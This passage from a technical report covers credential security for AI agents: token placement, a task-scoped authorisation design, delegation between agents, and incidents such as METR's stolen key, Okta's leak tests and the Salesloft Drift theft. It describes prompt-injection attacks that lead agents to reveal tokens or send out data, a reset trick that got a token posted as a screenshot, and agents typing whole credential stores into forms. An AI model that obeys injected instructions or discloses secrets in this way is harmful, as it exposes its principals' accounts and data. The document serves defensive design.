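Suppose the accounts agent needs the timber supplier's September invoices, and the memo on an earlier invoice contains an instruction to reveal the ledger credential. Suppose also that an intruder has separately taken over the operating-system account that runs the harness, but doesn't have administrator rights. How much the memo's author and the intruder can each obtain depends on where the furniture maker keeps the credential.

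**An environment variable.** This is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts itself. Most API keys for MCP servers arrive this way, as Skverer found. The request would run as follows:

1. An administrator stores the token under the name `LEDGER_TOKEN` and starts the harness.
2. The model asks for a shell command that requests the invoices, and writes `$LEDGER_TOKEN` where the token belongs.
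3. The shell replaces the name with the token and sends the request.
4. The ledger returns the invoices, and the harness adds them to the prompt.

If the run goes as intended, the model never sees the token. But a command that lists all environment variables would print it, and the harness would add the output to the prompt. The harness could remove the variable before it runs the model's commands, but then the command in step 2 would stop working.

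**A proxy that adds the credential.** The proxy runs under a different account or on a different machine:

1. The model's command requests the invoices without any credential, and the network settings send the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy checks that the destination is the ledger and adds the token to the header.
3. The ledger checks the token and returns the invoices.
4. The proxy passes them to the harness.

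MiniScope, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential.

Small mistakes can undo the protection. If the proxy added the token to every request, whatever its destination, a prompt-injected model could use a request to send the token to the attacker's server. If the ledger returned an error page that repeated the request's headers, the agent would receive the token unless the proxy removed it from the response. The proxy also has to read the request to add a header, so the agent's encrypted connection must end at the proxy.

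**A vault that exposes only handles.** A vault is a server that stores secrets. An ordinary vault gives a secret to any program with the right to it, and from then on the secret is only as safe as that program's memory. A stricter vault lets programs see only a handle, which is a name such as `ledger-read` that has no use outside the vault:

1. The model asks for the September invoices and names the handle.
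2. The harness proves its identity to the vault and passes on the request.
3. The vault checks whether this harness may use `ledger-read` for this operation, then sends the request to the ledger with the token.
4. The vault returns the invoices to the harness.

The harness shouldn't need a stored password for step 2, because that would be one more secret to protect. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault added support for SPIFFE identities, which a harness can obtain without a password. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a stricter research design in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A custodian that holds the credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

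**A signing service backed by a security chip or enclave.** The service's chip generates a key pair and never releases the private key. The authorisation server binds the harness's token to the public key:

1. The model asks for the September invoices.
2. The harness writes a DPoP proof for the request and sends it to the signing service.
3. The chip signs the proof, and the service returns the signature.
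4. The harness sends the ledger the request with the token and the signed proof, and the ledger checks both.

Keeping the key in a chip works only if the ledger supports key-bound credentials. A chip can't protect a plain API key in the same way, because the key would have to leave the chip with every request. A simple chip also signs whatever data it receives, usually a hash, so it can't distinguish a request for invoices from a request for payroll. A program running in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor, could read the request and apply a rule before signing.

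| Placement | What an injected model can obtain | What an intruder in the harness's account can obtain | Works with a plain API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The token itself | The token itself, for use from any computer | Yes |
| Proxy | Responses to any request the proxy accepts | The same responses, until someone removes the intruder | Yes |
| Vault with handles | Results of any operation the vault allows | The same results, for as long as the intruder can act as the harness | Yes |
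| Signing service | Responses to any request the harness submits for signing | Signatures on any request the service accepts, and a token that is useless without them | No |

An intruder with administrator rights on the machine running the proxy or vault could probably read the credentials from its memory. A chip or enclave is designed to keep the key secret even from that intruder, but the intruder could still request signatures.

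A broker that serves many agents holds many credentials, so a break-in there would do more damage than a break-in at one harness. NIST advises designers to limit how much data is exposed if any single key is compromised. For a broker, this means giving each agent or task its own narrow credential instead of using one powerful credential for all.

Moving the token out of the environment variable and behind a proxy brings the largest improvement. The furniture maker could do this with the tokens its ledger already accepts. The two later placements add protection mainly against intruders. They add little to the proxy's protection against a prompt-injected model, because with all three the model can't obtain the credential but can still cause the harness to use it.

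### Using a key without stealing it

That remaining power is the main objection to this position. If the model follows an instruction in the memo to fetch every supplier's invoices and attach them to the next portal posting, the chip signs each proof and the ledger returns the data, even though nobody has copied a key. A signature proves that the sender controls the key, but not that the request serves the clerk's purpose in starting the task.

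Surapani and colleagues explain the problem with two graphs. The first records who gave authority to whom, for example from the clerk to the furniture maker's agent and then to the tool that reads the ledger. The second records where the agent's information came from, such as the clerk's instruction or an invoice memo. The ledger appears in both because the agent needs permission to use it and it contains text that strangers wrote. A signature is evidence about the first graph only. Deciding whether to allow the request also requires the second graph, to establish whether the text that prompted the request was allowed to prompt it.

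Stronger proof of the agent's identity wouldn't help either. Otsuka and colleagues write that a workload credential authenticates "the container and not the content". An injected instruction doesn't change the machine the agent runs on or the software image that started it. If the accounts agent's credential expired in the middle of the attack, the agent would still pass the provisioning component's checks and receive a new one.

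Ordinary key management only partly addresses this problem. NIST considers a key compromised when someone can use it for the wrong purpose, but its example is a technical one, in which a signing key is used to establish other keys. Its rules also require a system to check that whoever requests an operation is authorised to do so, but the harness is authorised, so the check succeeds.

Surapani and colleagues cite studies in which injected text changed whether an application called a service or disclosed data. Agents can also disclose too much during office work. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* cites CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark of simulated company workflows that measured privacy-violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% and leakage of up to 26.7%. These figures cover improper disclosure in general, not how often prompt injection succeeds. They suggest that an agent with legitimate access to data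 may still send it where it shouldn't.

Keeping the credential away from the model still limits an attack. A thief with a copied five-minute token could send 1,500 requests on average, from any computer. Someone who steers the model can act only while the agent is running, with the tools it has and at the speed of its harness. If the monthly summary takes 40 model calls and each leads to one request, the attacker can send fewer than 40 requests. This greatly restricts an attacker who copies invoices one at a time, but makes no difference if the attacker needs only one false payment.

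### The Agent Access Model

Silverlock's paper, which the network and security company Cloudflare published on its blog in August 2026, offers a reply to this objection. It keeps the key in the harness, but also checks every request against the task and takes away some of the agent's rights once it has read sensitive data. The process works like this:

1. A person writes a template for each kind of task. For the monthly summary, it might allow reading invoices and posting totals to the supplier's portal.
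2. When a task starts, an access engine works out the task limit, which is the most that this run may do.
3. An identity broker issues a credential that expires no later than the task and is bound to a key in the harness.
4. When the model asks for an action, an adapter builds the complete request, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and every argument that affects how much the request covers. It then freezes the request so that nothing can change it.
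5. The access engine compares the frozen request with the task limit.
6. If the request is within the limit, the adapter carries out exactly that request. Otherwise the harness refuses it.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover a request's query or body. If the request isn't frozen, faulty or compromised software could check a request for the timber supplier's invoices and then send one for another supplier's.

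The task limit contains only what every relevant party allows:

*R*₀ = *T* ∩ *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *P*

Here *T* is the set of actions the template allows, *U* is the set the person who started the task may take, *S* is the set the agent's service may take, and *P* is the set the organisation and the resource's owner permit. The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all four sets. If the template allows reading all invoices but the clerk may read only the timber supplier's, the agent can read only those.

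The limit then shrinks as the agent works. Some events, such as reading protected data, trigger the removal of rights that the organisation listed in advance. If *D*(*e*) is the set of rights that event *e* removes, then:

*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ − *D*(*e*)

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because a task can lose rights but can't gain them. Neither the model nor a person can restore a lost right during the task, so work that needs it has to begin as a new task with fresh authorisation.

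### An attack on a finance agent

Silverlock illustrates the design with a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance team's message channel. When the task begins, the agent also has the right to open a support case with the processor.

1. The harness fetches the processor's report. The organisation's policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
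2. The system removes the agent's rights to contact the processor and to open support cases. The harness and the network controls confirm that they have applied the change.
3. The harness releases the report to the model, and the agent reads the two ledgers.
4. A memo in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The model tries to do so, and the harness refuses.
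5. The model tries to connect to the processor directly, and the network controls refuse that as well.
6. The agent posts its summary through a fixed form that accepts a status and numeric totals but no free text.

The attack fails even though the model followed the instruction. A fixed scope covering the whole task would have let the attack succeed, because opening a support case was permitted at the start. Steps 2 and 3 must happen in that order. If the harness released the report first, the model could send its contents to the processor before losing the right to do so.

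The furniture maker's task is harder to protect this way because the accounts agent has to send information out after reading the ledger. The currency agent needs the date and amount of every invoice, so the company can't close that connection. It could replace free-text messages with a form that accepts only dates and amounts. The supplier's portal could receive a single total.

A field that accepts any 12-digit number can still leak data. It has 10¹² possible values (about 2⁴⁰), so an injected model could hide roughly five characters of other data in each posting. An attacker could also have the model post a false total that the form would accept. The harness could prevent both by calculating the total itself from the ledger's records and the converted amounts, so that the model decides only when to post it. Silverlock acknowledges that the ratchet doesn't prove every permitted output safe,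 and that data can still leak through a form that allows too much or an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

### Costs and limits

*The Agent Access Model* is a reference architecture, which describes the parts of a system and what each must guarantee, but not the exact messages they exchange. Existing standards provide short-lived, key-bound credentials, but none defines the ratchet or how the harness and the network should share its state. The finance agent is an illustration, and Silverlock gives no figures for how many attacks the design stops or how much it slows an agent down. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells the kind of programmable network and computing platform where the paper recommends placing these controls.

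Someone has to write and maintain the templates. The number of templates depends on how many kinds of task the company has, not on how often each one runs, so this is manageable for a monthly summary but much harder for open-ended work. If the accounts agent needs a credit note outside its task limit, it has to stop, and someone has to authorise a new task. Protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers its classification.

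Silverlock proposes using the agent's activity records to improve the templates. A right that goes unused over many successful runs may be unnecessary, and a refusal that repeatedly causes failures may show that the template is too narrow. But an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused right may be needed for a rare emergency. So a person must approve each change, and approved changes apply only to future tasks.

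The company also has to classify its data. If it marks almost everything as protected, the ratchet blocks harmless work along with attacks. If it marks too little, the agent keeps its outgoing connections after reading something sensitive.

Each removal of rights takes time because the harness has to hold back the protected response until every enforcement point has adopted the new limits, discarded earlier decisions and confirmed the change. The harness must also cancel or finish work already in progress, and the network has to close or recheck open connections. If any confirmation doesn't arrive, the harness withholds the response. This is safe, but a fault in the shared control system can then stop every agent that depends on it.

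The checks work only on requests that pass through them. If the agent can open a connection that avoids both the harness and the network controls, the task limit isn't enforced on that connection. A tool server run by another company may also contact other services, and the furniture maker can't check those requests. The network controls can usually identify the destination of an encrypted request, but they can't read its contents unless the encryption ends at a point the furniture maker controls.

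The design also assumes that each task has a single, fixed set of rights. Silverlock says he doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete system for agents that serve several people with different rights. Suppose the finance clerk and a warehouse manager share an agent, and only the clerk may see supplier prices. If the agent has read the prices for the clerk, it might use them in an answer to the manager. The furniture maker could run a separate task for each person, or give the shared agent only the rights they have in common, but either choice would make the agent less useful.

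Silverlock suggests starting with one agent that has a limited job and works with important records. The company would give it a short-lived credential for each task instead of a permanent key, and send its tool calls and network traffic through enforced checks. The accounts agent is a good candidate because it makes the same few requests every month. The furniture maker could list those requests, keep the ledger token behind a proxy and have the harness calculate the total before building anything as elaborate as the ratchet.

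## What happens when agents leak or copy credentials

Several organisations have described in detail how credentials leaked from AI agents or from the companies that run them. Following each position on agent credentials would have limited a different part of the damage, so these cases help show how useful each one is.

### The theft of METR's key

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has described how an intruder stole one of its API keys in March 2026:

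1. A METR researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server and controlled them through a web dashboard. The server contained an API key for METR's general account with a model provider.
2. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login. An AI had written much of its code, and a fault silently turned the login off, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days.
3. An intruder found it. METR suspects that the intruder searched records of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.
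4. The intruder asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it.
5. The intruder also added an SSH key to the server. SSH is a standard way of logging in to a remote computer, so the intruder could now return at will.
6. Over three weeks, the intruder used the stolen API key to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

That is about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, but it also got no bill that would have alerted anyone. METR's own evaluations use a lot of model time and often produce strange errors about usage limits, so its staff were used to both. Some users of its usage dashboard also couldn't see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit. The provider offered no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

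METR traced the abuse to the server once it realised that no evaluation explained the extra use. It shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, and later added spending alerts to its keys where it could. METR investigated and found no theft beyond the one key.

Other companies face the same kind of theft. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google's researchers have seen attackers stealing access to paid AI services.

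### What agents disclose under test

In *Phishing the agent* (2026), Kirk and Daly of the identity software vendor Okta tested how readily agents give up secrets. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through chat apps such as Telegram, with several different models.

For one test, Kirk and Daly built a website for an invented pie business, with a form that asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent used dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers left out the usual safety restrictions. They told the agent in its instructions that it had access to a credential management tool, but the only task they gave it was to complete the form. The agent typed its whole credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, into the email field.

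In another test, Kirk and Daly asked an agent for the refresh token of a test Gmail account. The agent sent the token through Telegram, then warned that sending it there was a security risk and that its user should revoke it. They don't say which model this agent used.

A third test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account, and that the owner had given the agent full access to the computer, including the store where macOS keeps passwords. The attack went as follows:

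1. The tester asked the agent to fetch an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed a refresh token in a terminal window on the computer.
2. The tester reset the agent, which removed the earlier conversation from its context.
3. The tester asked for a screenshot of the desktop, where the token was still visible, and told the agent to post it in the chat. The agent did so.

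Kirk and Daly say that models usually resist copying and sending secrets. In this case, the agent sent an image after the reset had removed any record that the image contained a token.

The tests show that such disclosures can happen, but not how often. Kirk and Daly don't give the number of trials, and they report that the model refused in other cases. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says the team "just started playing around with OpenClaw" to learn what agents would divulge or protect. A single trial that ended in disclosure would be statistically compatible with any true rate from about 2.5% to 100%. If the team chose the most striking results from many trials, the rate would be even harder to estimate.

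### Leak rates for phishing

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leak account data in phishing attacks, where an attacker imitates a real service to collect passwords and other private data. They gave seven models the details of invented accounts at fictional services. In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the other, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox. Half of the scenarios in each setting involved phishing and half were genuine. They counted a leak only when the agent submitted account data to the wrong place.

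The table shows five of the models. "Left undone" means that the agent submitted nothing in a genuine case.

| Model | Leaked when asked to log in | Genuine logins left undone | Leaked while sorting the inbox | Genuine inbox cases left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
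| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

When sorting inboxes, the agents often avoided leaks by doing nothing, so their low leak rates are less reassuring than they look. Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of phishing cases, but it also ignored 88.3% of the genuine requests.

The login rates include some cases that many people wouldn't call phishing. Ahmed and colleagues counted it as a leak when an agent sent a password to the correct address over an unencrypted connection. Opus 4.8 did this in 90.6% of such cases, which accounts for about 11 percentage points of its 31% rate. Someone on the network could have copied those passwords, but the agent had sent them to the right company.

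These are rates per phishing attempt, and real inboxes contain far fewer phishing messages than the test did. However, an attacker can try repeatedly. If an agent leaks in 1.8% of attempts and faces 50 in a year, its chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 60%, assuming the attempts are independent.

When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each service's official domain and told it to compare addresses before logging in, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. A credential broker could make the same comparison in ordinary code and refuse to send a password to any address that doesn't match, or over an unencrypted connection. It could also open the genuine login page itself, which the models rarely managed to do after encountering a fake link. GPT-5-mini did best, reaching the genuine service without leaking anything in 27.7% of cases.

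### The Salesloft Drift theft

Credentials can also leak without an agent revealing them. The US software company Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chat agent that many businesses connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift used OAuth tokens for these connections, and Salesloft kept the tokens in its own cloud account.

Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, says an intruder had access to its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so access to GitHub led to access to the cloud.

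Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August, including user lists, sales records and support cases. The intruder then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think that collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens.

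Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by early September. The first figure better reflects how many organisations were at risk, while the second depends on which companies had finished investigating and chose to speak. The harm also varied between customers. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was unaffected, but that the intruder had access to one email account through a separate connection, Drift Email.

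### How common leaked credentials are

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They searched the text and code of 17,022 skills, randomly sampled from the marketplace SkillsMP, for signs of credential handling. They then ran 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with hostile instructions in the content the skill read.

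They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Developers had built the leak deliberately in 83 of these and made mistakes in the other 437. Of the 437, 237 leaked in at most one of the three normal runs but did leak when the skill read hostile instructions, so ordinary testing would miss many of them. The 3.1% covers only one marketplace, doesn't weight skills by how many people use them, and would exclude leaks that the search terms didn't match.

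The most common mistake, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental problems, was printing a secret while testing the code and forgetting to remove the print command. On an ordinary computer, the printed text might appear only on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness adds it to the prompt. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token this way.

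Leaks in published code are much more common. GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Secrets for AI services increased by 81%, and commits written with AI assistants were about twice as likely to contain a secret, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*.

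However, GitGuardian also reports that public commits grew by 43% in the same year, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number of active developers grew by 33%, so secrets per developer barely changed. More people writing more code could explain most of the 2025 increase. The doubled rate for AI-assisted commits might partly reflect who uses AI assistants, because GitGuardian found that 54% of active developers made their first commit that year.

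How long leaked secrets keep working is more relevant to the choice of credential. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. Expiry dates would have ended most of that access even if nobody had noticed the leak.

Attackers are also collecting credentials faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from a September 2026 report by Google. An intruder who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems built agents from an AI coding chatbot and pre-written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. They compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, an average of at least one every 11 seconds. Automated searches like this weaken the protection of short-lived tokens, which depends largely on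 a token expiring before a thief finds it.

### Which remedies would have limited the harm

No remedy would have been sufficient in all four cases below.

| Incident | Short life | Key binding | Narrow scope | Spending limit | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's API key | Partial, because the intruder could return to the server | Partial, for the same reason | Limited the theft to public models, but not the amount used | Would have helped most | Protects the key, but needs a limit on use |
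| Credential store typed into a form | Partial | Only if the private key is elsewhere | Prevents it if the task gets no credentials | Helps only with paid services | Prevents it |
| Refresh token in a screenshot | Little | Only if the private key can't be copied | Partial | None | Prevents copying, but not misuse through the agent |
| Drift's tokens | Little | Substantial if the private keys can't leave a protected module | Substantial | None, though a limit on records would help | Little if the supplier runs it for everyone |

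If METR's key had been a token that expired after an hour, and the intruder had held only a copy, they could have run up at most about $1,190 of model use at the average rate. But the intruder could log in to the server and collect each new token, so the abuse could have continued for as long as they had that access.

Expiry would help with the credentials submitted in the form if the website's owner read them days later, but not if a program used them at once. It also wouldn't help with passwords, which usually stay valid until someone changes them. In the screenshot test and the Drift theft, the attacker obtained refresh tokens, so shortening the life of the access tokens would have changed little.

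With a key-bound token, the text that METR's agent revealed would have been useless without the matching private key. But if that key had been stored in an ordinary file on the server, the intruder could have copied it. If a security chip had held the key, the intruder could still have sent requests from the server and had the chip sign them. So key binding alone might not have ended the abuse before METR shut the server down.

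The agent in the form test typed out everything in its store, which would have included any private key kept there. The store also contained passwords and API keys, which key binding doesn't protect. In the screenshot test, the attacker could have asked for the private key as well as the token, unless the key was stored in a chip.

Key binding would have made the largest difference to the Drift theft. Larsen and colleagues link the intruder to network addresses that include servers at the hosting company DigitalOcean and exit points of Tor, which hides its users' locations, so the intruder was evidently using the tokens from outside Drift's cloud. If the tokens had needed signatures from keys locked in a hardware module in that cloud, the intruder would have had to stay there and get the module to sign every request. Salesloft could then have ended the theft from all its customers by closing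 access to the module. But if Salesloft had stored the private keys as ordinary files beside the tokens, the intruder could have taken both.

**Narrow scope** can limit what an intruder gains from a key. METR keeps keys for unreleased models separate from keys for public ones, and the researcher had only keys for public models. The intruder therefore gained no unreleased models or sensitive data from the key, but could still use public models without limit.

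An agent filling in an enquiry form needs no credentials, so it would have had none to reveal if the system had granted access task by task. Limiting what each stored credential could access would have helped less, because the agent disclosed them all together. In the screenshot test, the token could have given access only to what the owner had approved. A leaked token for reading a calendar would do less harm than one for sending email.

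The Drift intruder had narrower access to email than to Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues say the stolen email tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not for other accounts in the same company. In Salesforce, the intruder could list a customer's users and export its support cases. A website chat agent probably doesn't need every old support case, and withholding them would also have protected any passwords that people had written in them.

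A spending limit of $1,000 a day would have reduced METR's $600,000 to about $21,000 over three weeks. A limit for the whole organisation would have been much less useful, because it would have to be high enough for METR's largest evaluation, while a limit for each researcher or agent could be lower. But an intruder who uses up the day's allowance also stops the researcher's own work.

In the form test, a spending limit would have capped the loss from an API key for a paid service, but not from the passwords or the GitHub tokens. It wouldn't have helped in the screenshot test or the Drift theft, where the danger was access to private data. For private data, the equivalent is a limit on how many records one token can read. Larsen and colleagues quote a query that asked for up to 10,000 support cases at once. A limit of 500 records an hour would have blocked that query, but a thief reading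 at that rate could still have taken 120,000 records in ten days. Reaching the limit would therefore also have to trigger an alert.

METR's agent could not have revealed a key that only a broker held. The intruder could still have sent model requests through the broker from the compromised server, so the broker would have needed its own spending limit. METR could have set one because all requests pass through the broker, whereas the provider didn't offer a limit. The broker would have had to run on a different machine, in case the intruder had administrator rights on the server.

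A broker would have prevented the disclosure in the form test if it used the credentials itself instead of returning them to the model. In the screenshot test, there would have been no token to display. Until the owner recovered the Telegram account, the attacker could still have told the agent to read the owner's email through the broker.

In the Drift theft, the intruder took the tokens from Salesloft's cloud, so keeping them out of the model's prompt could not have protected them. A broker run by Salesloft would have had the same weakness as its token store, which let one intrusion expose hundreds of customers. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that attackers have already compromised gateways such as LiteLLM, which sit between agents and model providers, and that this could expose API secrets. If each customer ran its own broker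 and let Drift send requests through it, an intruder at Salesloft could still misuse the connections, but each customer could limit and record those requests and cut them off without waiting for Salesloft.

### Planning for copies

A company that lets a credential reach a model should assume that copies will remain in several places, and protect or search all of those places.

- **Program output and logs.** The harness can remove recognisable secrets from a tool's output before adding it to the prompt, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Such a filter can find a key with a familiar prefix but may miss a random password or an encoded token, so keeping secrets out of the output is safer.
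- **Screenshots.** A filter for text can't read an image. The harness could refuse screenshots while a secret is on the screen, or run the commands that handle secrets where the agent can't see them.
- **Memory.** OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in files, and someone who controls the agent can edit or delete them. In the screenshot test, the reset removed the agent's knowledge that it had displayed a token, but not the token. The harness should therefore keep its own record that a session has handled a secret.
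- **Messages.** In another Okta test, OpenClaw asked its user to type the login details for the social network X into a Telegram chat. The details would then be available to Telegram and to anyone else with access to the chat. If one agent sends a credential to another, the receiving agent's prompt and logs may keep copies too, possibly at a different company.
- **Backups.** Trail of Bits warns that backup software may copy configuration files, with the keys in them, to cloud storage. Deleting the original file leaves those copies intact.

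Deleting the text of a leaked credential is a poor response to a leak. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 code repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies that other people had made. The company has to cancel the leaked credential and issue a new one.

Cancelling a credential is easier if each agent has its own. If a dozen agents share a key, cancelling it stops all of them, which gives administrators a reason to delay. Separate credentials also make abuse easier to notice. METR's total use was so large and irregular that an extra $28,600 a day did not stand out. The same amount would have been much more obvious on a key belonging to one researcher's agents.

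The furniture maker can use a method from Chen and colleagues, who put a unique marker in each fake credential, to find out where its own copies go. It would give the accounts agent a marked fake ledger token and run the monthly task against a test ledger, once normally and once with a faulty response that repeats the request's headers. It would then search the prompts, logs, memory files, backups and messages to the currency agent for the marker, and check any screenshots by eye. It would need to fix each place where the marker appeared before giving the agent a real token.

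## Passing authority to other agents and tracing who acted

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, as the accounts agent does with the currency conversion. If there are only a few invoices, the accounts agent should copy out the dates and amounts and pass on no credential. But if suppliers keep correcting their invoices while the conversion runs, the currency agent has to read the current figures from the ledger, so the accounts agent has to give it some access.

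Bucci and colleagues count this as delegation only if the company can cancel the recipient's access separately and attribute each use to the recipient. They compare anything less to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in.

### Three ways to hand over the work

**Forwarding the token.** The accounts agent sends the currency agent its five-minute ledger token. The currency agent can now read every invoice, and the ledger logs its requests under the names of the clerk and the accounts agent. The company can't stop the currency agent without also stopping the accounts agent. Forwarding the token therefore fails both parts of the test.

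**Exchanging the token.** The furniture maker's authorisation server issues a second token for the currency agent:

1. The currency agent sends the accounts agent a short-lived token that identifies it.
2. The accounts agent sends that token to the authorisation server, together with its own ledger token and the narrower scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its rules and returns a new token for the ledger.
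4. The accounts agent passes the new token to the currency agent.

**Passing a capability.** The accounts agent adds caveats to its macaroon that limit it to the invoices table for ten minutes, and sends the narrowed copy to the currency agent. The ledger can't determine which of the two agents uses that copy. The accounts agent could add a caveat naming the currency agent, but the ledger would be relying on the accounts agent for that name. The signed grants in zCaps and UCAN are better here because the recipient has to sign each request with the private key that matches the public key in the grant.

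| | Forwarded bearer token | Exchanged token | Narrowed macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages before the currency agent can call the ledger | One | Four | One |
| Needs the authorisation server | No | Yes | No |
| Rights the currency agent receives | Everything the original token allows | Whatever the server's rules allow, ideally only dates and amounts | The invoices table, for ten minutes |
| What the ledger can log | The clerk and the accounts agent | The clerk, the currency agent and possibly the accounts agent | The macaroon's identifier and caveats |
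| Cancelling only the currency agent's access | Impossible | Cancel the new token if the ledger checks for cancellations, or wait for it to expire | Block a caveat unique to this hand-over, or wait for it to expire |

Token exchange is the best choice when an agent hands over authority once a month, because it leaves a better record and the three extra messages add almost no overhead. Capabilities are better for an agent that starts 40 sub-agents for 30 seconds each, since token exchange would require 40 exchanges and the agent would have to stop if the authorisation server failed.

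### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines the exchange in steps 2 and 3. The request contains a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf someone will act. It may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will act.

With impersonation, the new token names only the subject. If the accounts agent sent the clerk's token without an actor token, the currency agent would get a token that names only the clerk, and the ledger would treat the currency agent as the clerk.

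With delegation, the new token names both parties. It does this with a claim called `act`, short for "actor", and the authorisation server can put earlier actors inside it. If the exchange took place at 09:02 UTC on 30 September 2026, the decoded token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.maker.example",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "aud": "ledger.maker.example",
  "scope": "invoices:amounts",
  "iat": 1790758920,
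  "exp": 1790759220,
  "act": {
    "iss": "agents.currency.example",
    "sub": "currency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "accounts-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the currency agent as the current actor. The `iss` beside the agent's name shows which company assigned that name. The inner `act` identifies the accounts agent, which handed over the work. The new scope covers only dates and amounts.

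Jones and colleagues allow the ledger to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main claims. Earlier actors are listed only for information. So if the furniture maker wants to refuse requests that have passed through a particular agent, its authorisation server has to apply that rule during the exchange. The server can also check the clerk's token for a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for the clerk. That works for the currency agent, which the company knows in advance, but not for an agent that the accounts agent finds during the task.

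The standard leaves much of the protection to the server's own rules. It suggests limiting the new token's scope and lifetime, but doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It also lets each operator decide whether whoever requests an exchange must authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that without authentication, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

### Longer chains

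Suppose the currency agent passes some of the work to a third agent, which gets its exchange rates from a fourth. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for building or checking a chain across several exchanges. An agent that exchanges a token twice, perhaps to narrow its scope, may appear twice in the chain, so an investigator could mistake one agent's work for two hand-overs. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a related gap, the lack of a consistent way across different kinds of token to represent actors or show what type of entity each one is.

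Prasad and colleagues propose a stable identifier for the whole workflow, which the authorisation server creates at the start and keeps through every exchange. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards the next party, not when it receives a token. The company chooses what evidence the chain needs. In "declared" chains, everyone relies on the authorisation server to report the earlier steps correctly. In "verified" chains, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and each new token includes a cryptographic commitment to the steps so far.

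The signed version matters most when the chain crosses companies. If the furniture maker and the currency company disagree about who passed on the invoices, records from the furniture maker's own server aren't neutral evidence. A signature from the currency agent's key would be stronger evidence, provided the key was in the agent's harness and nobody had copied it, but it wouldn't show whether an injected instruction had caused the hand-over. The proposal is an individual draft and doesn't cover whether the contents of a request are safe.

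### Cancelling access along a chain

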